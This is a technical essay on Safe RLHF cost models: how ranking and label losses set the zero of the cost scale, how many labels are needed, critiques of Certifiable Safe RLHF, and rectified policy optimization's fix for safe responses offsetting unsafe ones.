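| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two responses by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
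| Classifying a response as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

A ranking accuracy of about 75% is better than it looks, because the workers agreed with each other on only 66.5% of safety judgements. If that figure describes comparisons, it limits the accuracy a model can reach. Two workers who each give the majority answer 79% of the time agree with probability 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%. A model that always gave the majority answer would then match a single worker 79% of the time. The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others.

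The fall in classification accuracy after the first round has several possible causes. From the second round on, researchers added prompts designed to break the latest chatbot, and the chatbot's responses had changed as well. The training settings also differed slightly. Dai and colleagues don't separate these effects.

Classification accuracy depends only on the sign of the cost. A model that gives every safe response a cost of −0.1 scores the same as one that gives them all −10, although the two would affect an average-cost constraint very differently. A safe response's distance below zero depends on the other responses to the same prompt.

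### Prompts with only one kind of response

Take all the responses to one prompt and add b to their costs. The ranking loss doesn't change, and the label loss becomes

Σ log(1 + e^(c + b)) over the safe responses + Σ log(1 + e^(−c − b)) over the unsafe ones.

Raising b increases the first sum, and lowering it increases the second. If the prompt has both safe and unsafe responses, the loss grows without bound in either direction, and exactly one value of b minimizes it. If every response is safe, the second sum is empty, so the loss keeps falling as b falls.

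For the soup prompt from the previous section, the L2 penalty put the ordinary recipe at −0.5 and the salty one at 0.5, and workers would presumably label both safe.

| Added to both costs | Ordinary recipe | Recipe with too much salt | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| −2 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.28 |
| −5 | −5.5 | −4.5 | 0.015 |
| −10 | −10.5 | −9.5 | 0.0001 |

The labels correct the absurd result for salty soup, but they don't determine whether its cost should be −1.5 or −9.5. The costs drift upwards in the same way for the weapon prompt, where both responses are unsafe.

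Something else has to stop the drift, possibly the end of training. The label loss pushes a safe response's cost down more weakly as the cost falls, because the slope of the loss is σ(c), which is 0.38 at a cost of −0.5 and 0.007 at −5. If the prompt's offset could move freely at a constant learning rate, each doubling of the training time would eventually lower the costs by about another 0.7. Dai and colleagues went through their data twice in each round.

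A penalty on large costs stops the drift at a finite value. Dai and colleagues used no such penalty in the first round and one with a strength of 0.01 in the second and third. They don't report where the drift would stop, but their loss function implies it. For a prompt whose responses are all safe, with raters evenly split on which is worse, the label loss and the penalty balance at a cost of about −3.4. Doubling the penalty would move this point to −2.8, and halving it would move it to −3.9. The threshold in those two rounds was −3, so with twice the penalty, even responses that everyone calls safe could have had costs above the threshold. This calculation ignores that training time is finite and that one network handles all the prompts.

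If a network could only shift the costs of all prompts together, a dataset with both safe and unsafe labels would limit the shift in both directions for every prompt. A network that can give each prompt its own offset isn't limited this way, because labels on one prompt don't constrain the offset of another. Real networks fall between these cases, so the cost of a soup recipe depends on how similarly the network treats soup and prompts that have both safe and unsafe responses. Dai and colleagues also applied weight decay, which indirectly limits the drift by shrinking the network's parameters during training.

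One-sided prompts become more common as a chatbot improves. On the evaluation prompts, 53.08% of the original model's responses were harmful, against 2.45% after three rounds. If responses to the same prompt were independent, 25% of prompts with three responses and 3% of those with six would be one-sided at the first rate, compared with 93% and 86% at the second. The true shares are probably higher because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Adding prompts that still draw harmful responses, as Dai and colleagues did, counteracts this trend, as does sampling responses at several levels of randomness.

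Evidence from a different kind of model also suggests that examples from both sides matter more than the zero itself. *ZeroPoint* (2026) describes a model that chooses among options by giving each a number called an energy, and can abstain if none fits. Abstaining always has an energy of 0. Most of the benefit came from training on examples in which no option was right, while fixing the zero added a small but consistent improvement. The fixed zero has not yet been tested directly in the full version of the model.

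The equivalent remedy for cost models is to add whichever kind of response, safe or unsafe, a prompt lacks. Researchers can add a refusal to a prompt whose responses are all unsafe, but it's harder to think of a plausible unsafe answer to a harmless prompt, such as a question about soup.

### How many labels are needed?

Dai and colleagues collected a label for every response, but far fewer are needed if comparisons have already produced a perfect ranking. A single boundary among n ranked responses can lie below them all, above them all, or between two neighbours, which gives n + 1 possible places. A binary search labels the middle remaining response at each step, ruling out about half of the remaining places. It takes log₂(n + 1) labels, rounded up, which is 10 for 1,000 responses. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, give an upper limit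 of log₂ n + 2 labels for a version that labels the two extremes first.

Comparisons within prompts don't produce one ranking across all prompts, so each prompt needs its own search for the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. With three responses, the boundary has four possible places, and finding it takes two labels. With four to six responses, it takes three. For 10,000 prompts with six responses each, that makes 30,000 labels, compared with 60,000 for labeling every response. If all 60,000 responses were in a single ranking and one boundary applied to them all, 16 labels would be enough. But sorting just 1,000 responses into a ranking can take at least 8,530 comparisons, even if every comparison is correct.

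A cost model can also learn from fewer labels by using the features of the responses. Kane and colleagues study points that a straight line divides into two classes. In the worst case, a learner that can only ask for labels has to ask about almost every point. If it can also ask which of two points is closer to the line, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Their algorithm asks for the labels of 30 random points, uses comparisons to find the point closest to the line on each side, and infers the labels of many others from the geometry. In three or more dimensions, the learner may again need a number of questions proportional to the number of points. It needs far fewer if there is a clear gap around the boundary or if a few digits are enough to describe each point. All of these results assume that every answer is correct.

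One wrong label can make binary search discard the half that contains the boundary. Asking several people about the same response reduces this risk, but near the boundary this takes many answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and rather cautious bound, 12 answers are enough to find the majority view with 95% confidence if 90% of people would call the response unsafe. The bound gives 185 answers if 60% would, and over 4,600 if 52% would.

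*Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) allows for such noise in both labels and comparisons. It calls a label a "pull" and a comparison a "duel", and the task is to find every item above a threshold. The algorithm compares each item with random others, ranks the items by how often they win, and searches the ranking for the threshold using repeated labels. It then classifies the items that are clearly above or below the threshold and repeats the process on the rest with more comparisons.

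In two examples where few of the K items lie near the threshold, the number of labels the algorithm needs grows at most with the square of log K. Without comparisons, that number must grow at least in proportion to K. About log K labels are necessary even with a perfect ranking. Completing the ranking before the search proved impractical. In one simulation, ranking 20 items took hundreds of millions of comparisons, mostly to separate items that were nearly equal.

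The advantage was smaller on real data, which consisted of up to 491 reading passages with difficulty levels from 1 to 12. The task was to find passages at level 7 or above, using comparisons simulated from a model of real ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because many passages were at levels 6 and 7, just below and at the cutoff. Simulations with items at those levels gave similar results. Safety data may well have the same problem, since researchers often most want to examine borderline responses.

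An earlier paper by the same lead author, *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), proves that no number of comparisons reduces the number of labels needed to place the threshold itself. That number depends on how noisy the labels are near the threshold. If every label is clearly more reliable than a coin toss, the number needn't grow much as the permitted error shrinks. Under one of the paper's conditions for noisier labels, halving the permitted error quadruples the number.

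Their other limit concerns mistakes in the ranking. Suppose faulty comparisons have shuffled together two groups in the middle of an otherwise correct ranking, one containing a tenth of all items, all safe, and the other containing another tenth, all unsafe. Two items drawn at random come from opposite groups 2% of the time, and half of those pairs are in the wrong order, so only 1% of all pairs rank an unsafe item as safer than a safe one. Yet any threshold within the shuffled part misclassifies 10% of all items. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if a share ν′ of pairs is wrong in this way, the error at the best threshold can be as high as √ν′. Getting this worst-case error down to 1% requires a ν′ of 0.01%.

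More labels can reduce that error if they also correct the costs of individual responses, as in the loss that Dai and colleagues used, but not if they only place the threshold. This is a good reason to label more responses than binary search requires, and the extra labels may take fairly little extra work, since the workers have to read every response for the comparisons anyway. Mixing labels with comparisons can help even when the aim is only to estimate scores. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) found that, with the total fixed at 10,000 answers, starting with five-point ratings and then moving to comparisons worked better than using comparisons throughout.

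Repeating a question helps only if the new answer is independent of the old one. In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) assume instead that an expert who is wrong about an item will give the same wrong answer every time. Their algorithm uses comparisons among many items to find a small set whose labels are probably correct, and infers other labels from that set. Where it can't infer a label, it returns "I don't know", and with high probability it makes no errors on the rest. A crowd of workers can make both independent and shared errors. Asking more workers averages out carelessness, but it doesn't help if all 70 have learned the same mistaken reading of a harm category from the same guide.

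## Can comparisons make a cost model call a safe response unsafe?

The loss that Dai and colleagues used has ranking terms and label terms, which conflict for some responses. If a safe response is ranked as less safe than another safe response, its label pushes its cost down while the comparison pushes it up. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue that enough of these comparisons outweigh the label, so the cost model treats a safe response as unsafe. They propose training the cost model on labels alone.

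### Ten comparisons against five labels

Their argument starts from the fact that K responses to a prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but need only K labels. Five responses, for example, give ten comparisons and five labels.

Pandit and colleagues then take a very safe response and hold its cost at −0.9. A second response is also safe, but workers always judge it more harmful than the first. If c is the second response's cost, N the number of comparisons and K the number of labels, the part of the loss that depends on c is

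−N log σ(c + 0.9) − K log σ(−c).

It is lowest where the upward push from the comparisons equals the downward push from the labels:

(N/K) · σ(−0.9 − c) = σ(c).

For c = 0.1, σ(c) is 0.525 and σ(−1) is 0.269, so N/K has to be about 1.95. Since N/K is (K − 1)/2, this means about 4.9 responses. With five responses, the second one gets a cost slightly above 0.1 even though all its labels are "safe".

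The arithmetic is correct, though the count slightly overstates the labels' weight relative to the comparisons. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so if it has one label and all the other responses are safer, the ratio of comparisons to labels is K − 1, and three responses are enough to produce the same error.

But the published loss doesn't count labels this way. It is an average over pairs, and each pair brings one ranking term and two label terms. With five responses, every response is in four pairs, so its label counts four times. There are 10 ranking terms and 20 label terms, and the ratio is the same for any number of responses. In the example, N comparisons bring N copies of the second response's label. N cancels, which leaves

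σ(−0.9 − c) = σ(c), so c = −0.45.

Solving both versions for the range of responses per prompt that Dai and colleagues collected gives:

| Responses | Comparisons | Cost of the second response, each label counted once | Cost with labels in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.31 | −0.45 |

When each pair has its own labels, the balance point is always half the cost of the safer response. That cost is negative, so the balance point is too, and no number of such comparisons can raise the second response's cost to zero.

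This check relies on the formula in the paper. A training program could implement it differently, for instance by storing each label once and averaging the two losses separately. Dai and colleagues released their code, so readers can look up how it counts labels.

### When every cost can move

The example holds one cost fixed, but training changes all of them. Minimising the loss then gives every safe response a cost below zero under two assumptions. The first is that the cost model can give each response any cost. The second is that workers never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one, though they may contradict each other about the order of two safe responses or two unsafe ones.

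To prove this, we divide the comparisons into those within a group (both responses safe, or both unsafe) and those across groups. Let W be the lowest value that the ranking loss within groups can approach. We choose costs that bring this loss close to W, then subtract t from the cost of every safe response and add t to the cost of every unsafe one. The gaps within each group don't change, so neither does that part of the loss. Across groups, the cost of each unsafe response rises relative to that of each safe one, and every cost moves in the direction that its label requires. As t grows, the rest of the loss shrinks towards 0, so the total can get as close to W as we like.

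If a safe response has a cost of 0 or more, its label loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the total loss is at least W + 0.69. The loss is a convex function of the costs, so gradient descent with small enough steps keeps lowering it towards W. Once the total is below W + 0.69, the cost of every safe response is negative, and it stays negative because the loss keeps falling.

The proof works even if each label counts only once. The counterexample only works if the safest response's cost stays at −0.9. If that cost can fall too, the second response's cost can fall with it.

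Repeating the labels in every pair gives safe responses extra protection against being called unsafe during training. If the safe response with the highest cost has a cost above zero, a comparison with a safer response pushes that cost up by at most 0.5, because the safer response is also safe and so its cost is no higher. The copy of the first response's label in the same pair pushes its cost down by more than 0.5, and comparisons with worse responses also push it down. The highest safe cost therefore falls whenever it is above zero, and an L2 penalty strengthens this effect.

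With one label per response, a safe response's cost can rise at first. Suppose all five responses to a prompt are safe, workers rank them consistently, and every cost starts at 0. Four comparisons each push the worst response's cost up by 0.5, and its single label pushes it down by 0.5. The label can't hold that cost at 0 until the other four costs have fallen well below 0, to about −1.9 if they are equal.

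If training ends before then, the error remains. A strong penalty can make it permanent by keeping the other costs from falling far enough. For example, with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the five squared costs, the cost of the worst safe response settles at about 0.26, but with a factor of 0.01 it settles below zero.

### Other ways to get the same error

The loss weights matter for the same reason as the counts. If a researcher multiplies the ranking loss by more than about 1.73 and leaves the label loss unchanged, the second response in the example gets a positive cost again, even when every pair includes labels.

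Contradictory data are a more likely cause. Suppose a worker labels a response safe but ranks it as more harmful than an unsafe response to the same prompt. If other data hold the unsafe response at a cost of 2, the label and the ranking balance at half of that, so the response labelled safe gets a cost of 1. This happens whether the label or the comparison is wrong. Some contradictory pairs probably exist. Dai and colleagues let workers mark pairs as invalid, but people who agree on only two thirds of safety judgements will sometimes give a label and a ranking that contradict each other.

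The remaining cause is shared parameters, which is the hardest to rule out because the same weights score every response. If workers find longer answers slightly more harmful on many harmless prompts, the network may come to assign higher costs to longer answers in general. A long, safe answer about medicines could then get a cost above zero, and so count as unsafe, unless the data also include enough similar answers labeled safe.

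A cost model can call a safe response unsafe even without comparisons. Suppose that 90% of the training responses that mention hacking are unsafe, and the model can't distinguish the safe ones from the unsafe ones. Training on labels alone would then give the whole group a cost of log 9, or about 2.2. Because this is above zero, the model would classify a safe lecture on network security as unsafe, and removing the ranking loss wouldn't fix the error.

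### A loss that doesn't follow from its costs

Pandit and colleagues give a second argument against the combined loss, using a safe response with a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.609. They report a ranking loss of 11.736 and a combined loss of 12.212, even though both costs have the right sign and are in the right order. They conclude that such a large penalty may move training away from these good costs.

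The stated costs give much smaller numbers. In the table below, the first column of numbers subtracts the safe response's cost from the unsafe response's cost, as the ranking loss should. The second uses the formula that Pandit and colleagues print, which reverses the subtraction.

| Term | Correct order | Order in the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss | 0.029 | 3.555 |
| Label loss, safe response | 0.336 | 0.336 |
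| Label loss, unsafe response | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Total | 0.436 | 3.962 |

The reversal looks like a notation error. Dai and colleagues use y_w for the more harmful response in their harm data, while Pandit and colleagues use it for the safe response without changing the formula. Neither order produces 11.736 or 12.212.

A large loss wouldn't establish the conclusion anyway, because the direction of training depends on the slope of the loss, not its size. With the correct order, the ranking term and the label terms in this example both push the safe response's cost further below zero and the unsafe response's cost further above it.

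### The replacement classifier

The mathematical case against comparisons is weak, but Pandit and colleagues also ran experiments, which found a very large difference between the two kinds of cost model. Their replacement is a classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open language model already tuned for conversation, and retrained its last six layers.

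The dataset has about 3,680 prompts with responses, of which 2,500 were used for training. A human expert wrote and labelled around 2,280. Another 550 came from the Safe RLHF data, and other language models generated 650, which people then checked. Many of the prompts are jailbreaks, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Others contain alarming words but have harmless answers, such as a lesson on ethical hacking. A response counts as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, even if the user has a harmless aim such as defending a server.

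The main results were:

| Test | Safe RLHF cost model | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as safe, out of 100 responses from a Safe RLHF chatbot | 11 | 76 |
| Share of those that people also judged safe | 100% | 96.1% |
| Safe responses recognised in Safe RLHF test data | 44 of 466 | 444 of 466 |
| Unsafe responses recognised in the same data | 534 of 534 | 526 of 534 |
| XSTest score on responses from a Safe RLHF chatbot | 0.07 | 0.91 |

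The Safe RLHF cost model clearly rejected far too much. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the model relying too heavily on keywords. But the underlying fault could be either a misplaced zero or a poor ranking. Moving the cut-off would fix the problem if the model ranks responses well and only its zero is too low, but no cut-off will help much if it ranks them badly.

### Wrong zero or wrong order?

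The results on the Safe RLHF test data suggest a misplaced zero point on the cost scale. All 44 responses that the cost model accepted were safe, although only 46.6% of the sample was safe. A random 44 would include about 20 safe responses. The model therefore separated safe from unsafe responses very well, at least at its lowest costs.

The cost model's overall accuracy in this test was 57.8%, compared with 53.4% for calling every response unsafe. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for the same kind of classification. Their results are hard to reconcile with the theory that comparisons outweigh labels, because the same loss produced those higher accuracies. A different version of the cost model or a different sample might explain part of the gap.

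A change of scale might also explain the misplaced zero. The cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe is zero, but Pandit and colleagues list its scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and don't explain the conversion. If they used the logistic function, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a cost of 0. If they used another conversion, 0.5 could correspond to a different cost, and the zero would appear misplaced only because of the test.

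The 100 responses from the Safe RLHF chatbot are also consistent with a misplaced zero, since all 11 that the cost model accepted were safe. But this is weaker evidence. The new classifier accepted 76 of the 100, and people judged 73 of those safe, so between 73 and 97 of the 100 were safe. The chance that 11 responses picked at random would all be safe is therefore between 3% and 70%.

On the same 100 prompts, the result was less reassuring for the chatbot that Pandit and colleagues trained. People confirmed that at least 90 of its responses were safe. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted 29, of which 26 were safe, which is no better than picking at random. Three unsafe responses aren't much evidence either, but the cost model may have ranked responses well on data like its own training set and less well on the prompts that Pandit and colleagues collected, many of which were jailbreaks.

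Individual examples show both faults. Suggestions for killing time at an airport scored 0.586, just on the unsafe side of 0.5, and a somewhat higher cut-off would have accepted them. A refusal to suggest a place for a murder scored 0.985. Advice for a dystopian novel on smuggling information past surveillance, whose human label is unsafe, scored 0.839, so any cut-off that accepts the refusal also accepts this advice.

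But these two responses answer different prompts. The model might still give the refusal a much lower cost than an answer that names a place for the murder. If so, the error is in the prompt offset: the network has learned that prompts about murder are dangerous and adds too much cost to every response to them, including refusals. Sensitivity to keywords would then come mostly from how the network generalises its labels, and comparing more responses to the same prompt would neither cause nor fix it.

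Pandit and colleagues report no results for the Safe RLHF cost model with a different cut-off. This would be easy to test because the scores already exist. Raising the cut-off step by step on the 1,000 labelled responses in the Safe RLHF test data would show how many of the 422 wrongly rejected responses the model accepts before it starts accepting unsafe ones.

### What the XSTest score measures

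XSTest can't settle the question. It contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. The score that Pandit and colleagues use is

0.7 × (harmless prompts handled correctly / 250) + 0.3 × (harmful prompts handled correctly / 200).

For the Safe RLHF cost model the counts were 18 and 14, and for the new classifier 225 and 187.

The cost models rate responses, not prompts, and most responses to the harmful prompts were refusals. Judging from the published examples, a cost model seems to be marked correct on a harmful prompt if it rates the refusal as safe. Both halves of the score then go up when the model rates responses as safe, and neither goes down when it rates an unsafe response as safe. A model that rated every response as safe would score 1. Human judgements of the same responses scored 0.89, slightly below the new classifier. The score of 0.07 therefore confirms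 that the Safe RLHF cost model rates too many responses as unsafe, but it doesn't measure how well the model ranks them.

### Swapping the cost models in training

Pandit and colleagues also tested the cost models in their main use, which is training a policy. They combined each cost model with two training methods. One was the Lagrangian method that Dai and colleagues used. The other keeps the weight on cost fixed and applies the penalty only when the average cost is over the threshold. People then judged the policies' responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

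| Cost model | Training method | Judged safe | Judged safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

WildGuard, another team's safety classifier, gave similar figures, as did a second set of prompts, taken from Pandit and colleagues' evaluation data. On those prompts, the Lagrangian produced 64.0% safe responses with the Safe RLHF cost model and 75.3% with the classifier.

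A misplaced zero can't explain this difference on its own. A cost model that overstates every cost by the same amount drives λ up, which should make the policy more cautious. The Safe RLHF cost model should then have produced a chatbot that refuses too much, but the chatbot gave more unsafe answers instead.

A poor ranking of responses to jailbreaks would explain that, but so would several other differences between the two cost models. The classifier started from a newer base model that already had safety training. It was also trained on many jailbreaks, labeled under a stricter rule about dangerous information. The test on 466 safe and 534 unsafe responses is the closest to a fair comparison, because Pandit and colleagues retrained the classifier for it on the Safe RLHF training data, but the base models still differed. To isolate the effect of comparisons, someone would have to train the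 same network on the same data twice, once with the ranking loss and once without it.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Dai and colleagues had already tried something close to that. They trained a chatbot using a safety classifier's logits (its raw scores before conversion into probabilities) as the cost. They judged this significantly worse at improving harmlessness than the cost model with both losses. They explain that comparisons give the policy a direction in which to improve, while the labels make it possible to adjust λ. They show the result only in a chart.

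Part of the conflict between the two papers may come from how they measured harm. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each response with one from the original model and pick the less harmful. Pandit and colleagues asked people whether each response was safe. A policy scores better in a comparison if it makes a safe answer safer or a terrible answer merely bad, but neither change affects a yes/no judgement. This would help explain why a cost model that used comparisons did better in the comparison test and a pure classifier did better in the yes/no test.

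The training signals also differ. The classifier that Pandit and colleagues built outputs a probability, and probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change with the logit. Two unsafe responses with logits of 4 and 8 get costs of 0.982 and 0.9997, so moving from the second to the first lowers the cost by only about 0.02. With logits as costs, as in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the same improvement would lower the cost by 4.

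### What a cost model loses without comparisons

In the four-response example, partial instructions (C) and full instructions (D) are both labeled "unsafe", so a classifier that has learned these labels perfectly gives both a cost of 1. If users find the full instructions more helpful, D has a higher reward at the same cost, so reward minus λ times cost is higher for D than for C for any λ. Training therefore favors full instructions over partial ones when the policy fails to refuse. With the first set of costs from that example, 0.5 for C and 2.5 for D, D scores higher than C only if its extra reward exceeds 2λ.

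Using logits restores some differences between unsafe responses, but these differences don't necessarily reflect how harmful the responses are. A well-calibrated logit measures how likely a person is to call a response unsafe. If 95% of people call a crude insult unsafe, its logit is 2.9. If only 70% call a set of instructions unsafe, because the rest don't notice that following them would produce a poison gas, the logit is 0.85. A rater who knows what the instructions do would judge them more harmful than the insult if asked to compare the two.

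Comparisons have a similar weakness, because the size of a gap also depends on how many raters agree. But one comparison between two unsafe responses ranks them, which two "unsafe" labels do not.

A per-response constraint requires only the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which a perfect classifier would supply. If the constraint allows some unsafe responses, as an expected-cost constraint does, it also matters which unsafe responses the policy gives. This matters during training too, before the policy has learned to refuse.

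Labels are simpler to collect than comparisons because a worker can label a single response, whereas a comparison needs two. Pandit and colleagues got their results with a few thousand examples. They acknowledge that yes/no labels miss degrees of harm and suggest severity scales or several classes instead. That would recover part of the ordering of responses without comparisons, but workers would have to agree on three boundaries for a four-grade scale instead of one.

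## Why can correct safe/unsafe labels still give a wrong expected cost?

Suppose a cost model puts every response on the correct side of zero and in the correct order. A chatbot's responses have a cost of −1 in 90% of cases and +8 in the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 8 = −0.1, so the chatbot meets a budget of 0 even though one response in ten is unsafe. If the unsafe responses had a cost of +10, every sign and rank would stay the same, but the average would be +0.1 and the chatbot would be over budget.

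An average depends on the size of each cost, and many different sizes fit the same signs and ranks. When the threshold is 0, multiplying every cost by the same positive number keeps the average on the same side of the threshold. But increasing only the positive costs, as in the change from +8 to +10, can move the average across it.

In principle, disagreement among raters determines the sizes of the costs. If raters compare two responses to the same prompt, one with a cost of −1 and the other with a cost of +8, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about one rater in 8,100 would call the safe response more harmful. If the unsafe response had a cost of +10 instead, about one in 60,000 would. Labels help a little more, since about one worker in 3,000 would label a response with a cost of +8 safe, compared with one in 22,000 for a cost of +10. Distinguishing these cases would still take thousands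 of answers about a single response, far more than researchers collect.

### When safe responses offset unsafe ones

Even if costs were exact, averaging them would let very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of 0 even though half of its answers are unsafe.

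If safe responses have a cost of −s and unsafe ones a cost of u, a budget of 0 allows a share of unsafe responses of up to s / (s + u). For u = 8, this gives:

| Cost of each safe response | Largest share of unsafe responses allowed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 11% |
| −2 | 20% |
| −4 | 33% |
| −8 | 50% |

The unsafe responses are equally bad in every row. The labels don't determine which row applies, because costs on prompts with only safe responses can keep falling during training. A chatbot that answers many questions about soup could therefore give a larger number of harmful answers to other questions and stay within budget. The size of that increase would depend on how long the cost model had trained.

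Peng and colleagues looked for this effect in training. They used the reward and cost models Dai and colleagues released, and chose sets of prompts on which the average cost of the language model Alpaca-7B's responses started above, near or below 0. On the set that started below 0, nearly half of the responses were unsafe although the average was already within budget. Training with the usual constraint on the average didn't make the model safer there. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in a batch still had positive costs.

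### Penalising only positive costs

Their remedy, rectified policy optimization, replaces each cost c with its positive part, max(c, 0), before averaging. The objective becomes

R(π) − λ × average of max(c(x, y), 0),

minus the usual penalty for straying from the reference model. In the opening example, the average of the positive parts is 0.8 if the unsafe responses have a cost of +8, and 1.0 if they have a cost of +10. Neither is 0, so both versions violate the constraint. The safe responses contribute nothing, however negative their costs.

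The average of the positive parts is 0 only if no response has a positive cost. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that their problem is equivalent to a constraint on each response. If λ can rise without limit, any policy that ever produces a response with a positive cost gets an unlimited penalty, and any other policy gets none. This constraint depends only on the signs of the costs, so correct labels would be enough to decide whether a policy meets it.

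In each training step, the algorithm divides a batch into unsafe responses, which have positive costs, and safe ones, which don't. For safe responses, it improves only the reward. For unsafe responses, it improves reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. With λ = 15, an unsafe response's cost therefore has 15 times the weight of its reward. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average cost, counting negative costs as zero. That average can't be negative, so λ never falls.

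A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it can't meet the constraint exactly. If training continued, λ would rise to Peng and colleagues' cap of 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. At a fixed λ, the sizes of positive costs matter again. For example, with λ = 15, a response with a cost of 0.1 is worth giving if it increases the reward by more than 1.5.

These were the main results. For the fourth column, a program counted a response as safe if the response's cost was at most 0. For the last column, GPT-4o scored responses to a different set of prompts, and those scoring above 5 out of 10 counted as safe.

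| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Limit on average (Safe RLHF) | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | Positive costs only | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Limit on average (Safe RLHF) | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | Positive costs only | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

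With a limit on average cost, Llama3.2-3B's average was far below 0, yet the same cost model classified 23.3% of its responses as unsafe. The costs of all those unsafe responses could have been almost 30 higher without putting the average over budget.

The new method, which penalises positive costs, also did better on helpfulness. It raised Alpaca-7B's average reward by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. The methods were not compared under identical conditions, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the positive-part penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was one that Dai and colleagues had already trained and released. For Llama3.2-3B, the policy's learning rate was 2.5 times higher under the new method, so some of the gain may come from faster training.

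The method also depends more on the zero point. If the cost model gives an unsafe response a cost of −0.1, the penalty provides no reason to avoid it, whereas a limit on the average still favors a lower cost as long as λ is positive. If the cost model gives a safe response a positive cost, no other response can offset the mistake. Responses near the boundary therefore matter most, because classification errors are most likely there.

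### Why the positive part of the average isn't enough

The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, λ × max(average cost − τ, 0), also takes a positive part, but only after averaging. With the opening example's costs of −1 and +8 and a threshold of 0, the average is −0.1, so the penalty is 0. Taking the positive part of each cost before averaging would give a penalty of 0.8λ. Averaging first lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, and cutting off negative values afterwards can't undo that.

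Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety on average, not for each response. They argue that constraining every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst violation. Their theorem guarantees that if the fixed λ is large enough, the best policy's average cost exceeds the threshold by at most a small amount, which doesn't rule out individual unsafe responses. Their classifier limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones, because its costs lie between 0 and 1, so none can be negative. But with a threshold of 0.5, half of the responses could still have a cost of 1 if the rest had a cost of 0.

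### Robot costs with a long tail

In robot tasks, the constraint is often meant to apply to the average cost. A limit of 20 collisions per run on average allows one run with 40 if another has none. The cost model therefore has to estimate the average correctly, which is the problem Li and colleagues set out to solve.

They point out that the total cost of a run often has a heavy right tail, meaning that a few runs have very high costs. For example, one collision can leave a robot in a position where it keeps colliding. Suppose nine runs have 10 collisions each and a tenth has 120. The average is 21, so the policy exceeds a limit of 20 even though nine of the runs are below it. A cost model could give each of the nine runs a cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of +2. All the signs and ranks would be correct, but the average would be −0.7, so training would treat the policy as safe.

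Li and colleagues argue that the standard combination of ranking loss and label loss tends to produce this error because the learned costs are distributed roughly symmetrically. They support this with 5,000 runs of a navigation task. The true costs had a long right tail and an average above the limit, while the standard model's costs were fairly symmetric, with an average below the limit. They don't prove that the standard loss must produce the error.

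The way the answers were collected makes the problem harder. A program compared runs using their true costs and labelled a run safe if its total cost was within the limit. In the main experiments its answers contained no errors, so there were no disagreements from which to infer the size of a gap in cost. The cost model had one other source of information, because it adds up costs over the steps of a run. If it had learned the same cost for every collision and the same cost for every other step, then in runs of equal length each extra collision would raise the total by the same amount (ignoring discounting). If a total of zero also corresponded to the limit, the average total would have the correct sign whatever the unit of cost. The standard model evidently didn't learn these uniform costs well enough.

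### The dead zone

Their solution changes the label loss for unsafe runs. Safe runs keep the usual loss, −log σ(−c), but for unsafe runs it becomes

−log σ(c − δ),

where δ is a positive number. The interval from 0 to δ is the dead zone, and training pushes unsafe runs to costs beyond it. With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a cost of 0.5 has a label loss of 0.97 instead of 0.47, and the upward push on its cost is 0.62 instead of 0.38.

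The loss still treats a safe label as a comparison with an imagined run of cost 0, but it now treats an unsafe label as a comparison with one of cost δ, so the probabilities of the two labels no longer add up to 1. For a run of cost 0.5 with δ = 1, each probability is 0.38, for a total of 0.76. The loss now has a margin on the unsafe side, so unlike the standard label loss, it doesn't describe how often people would call a run unsafe.

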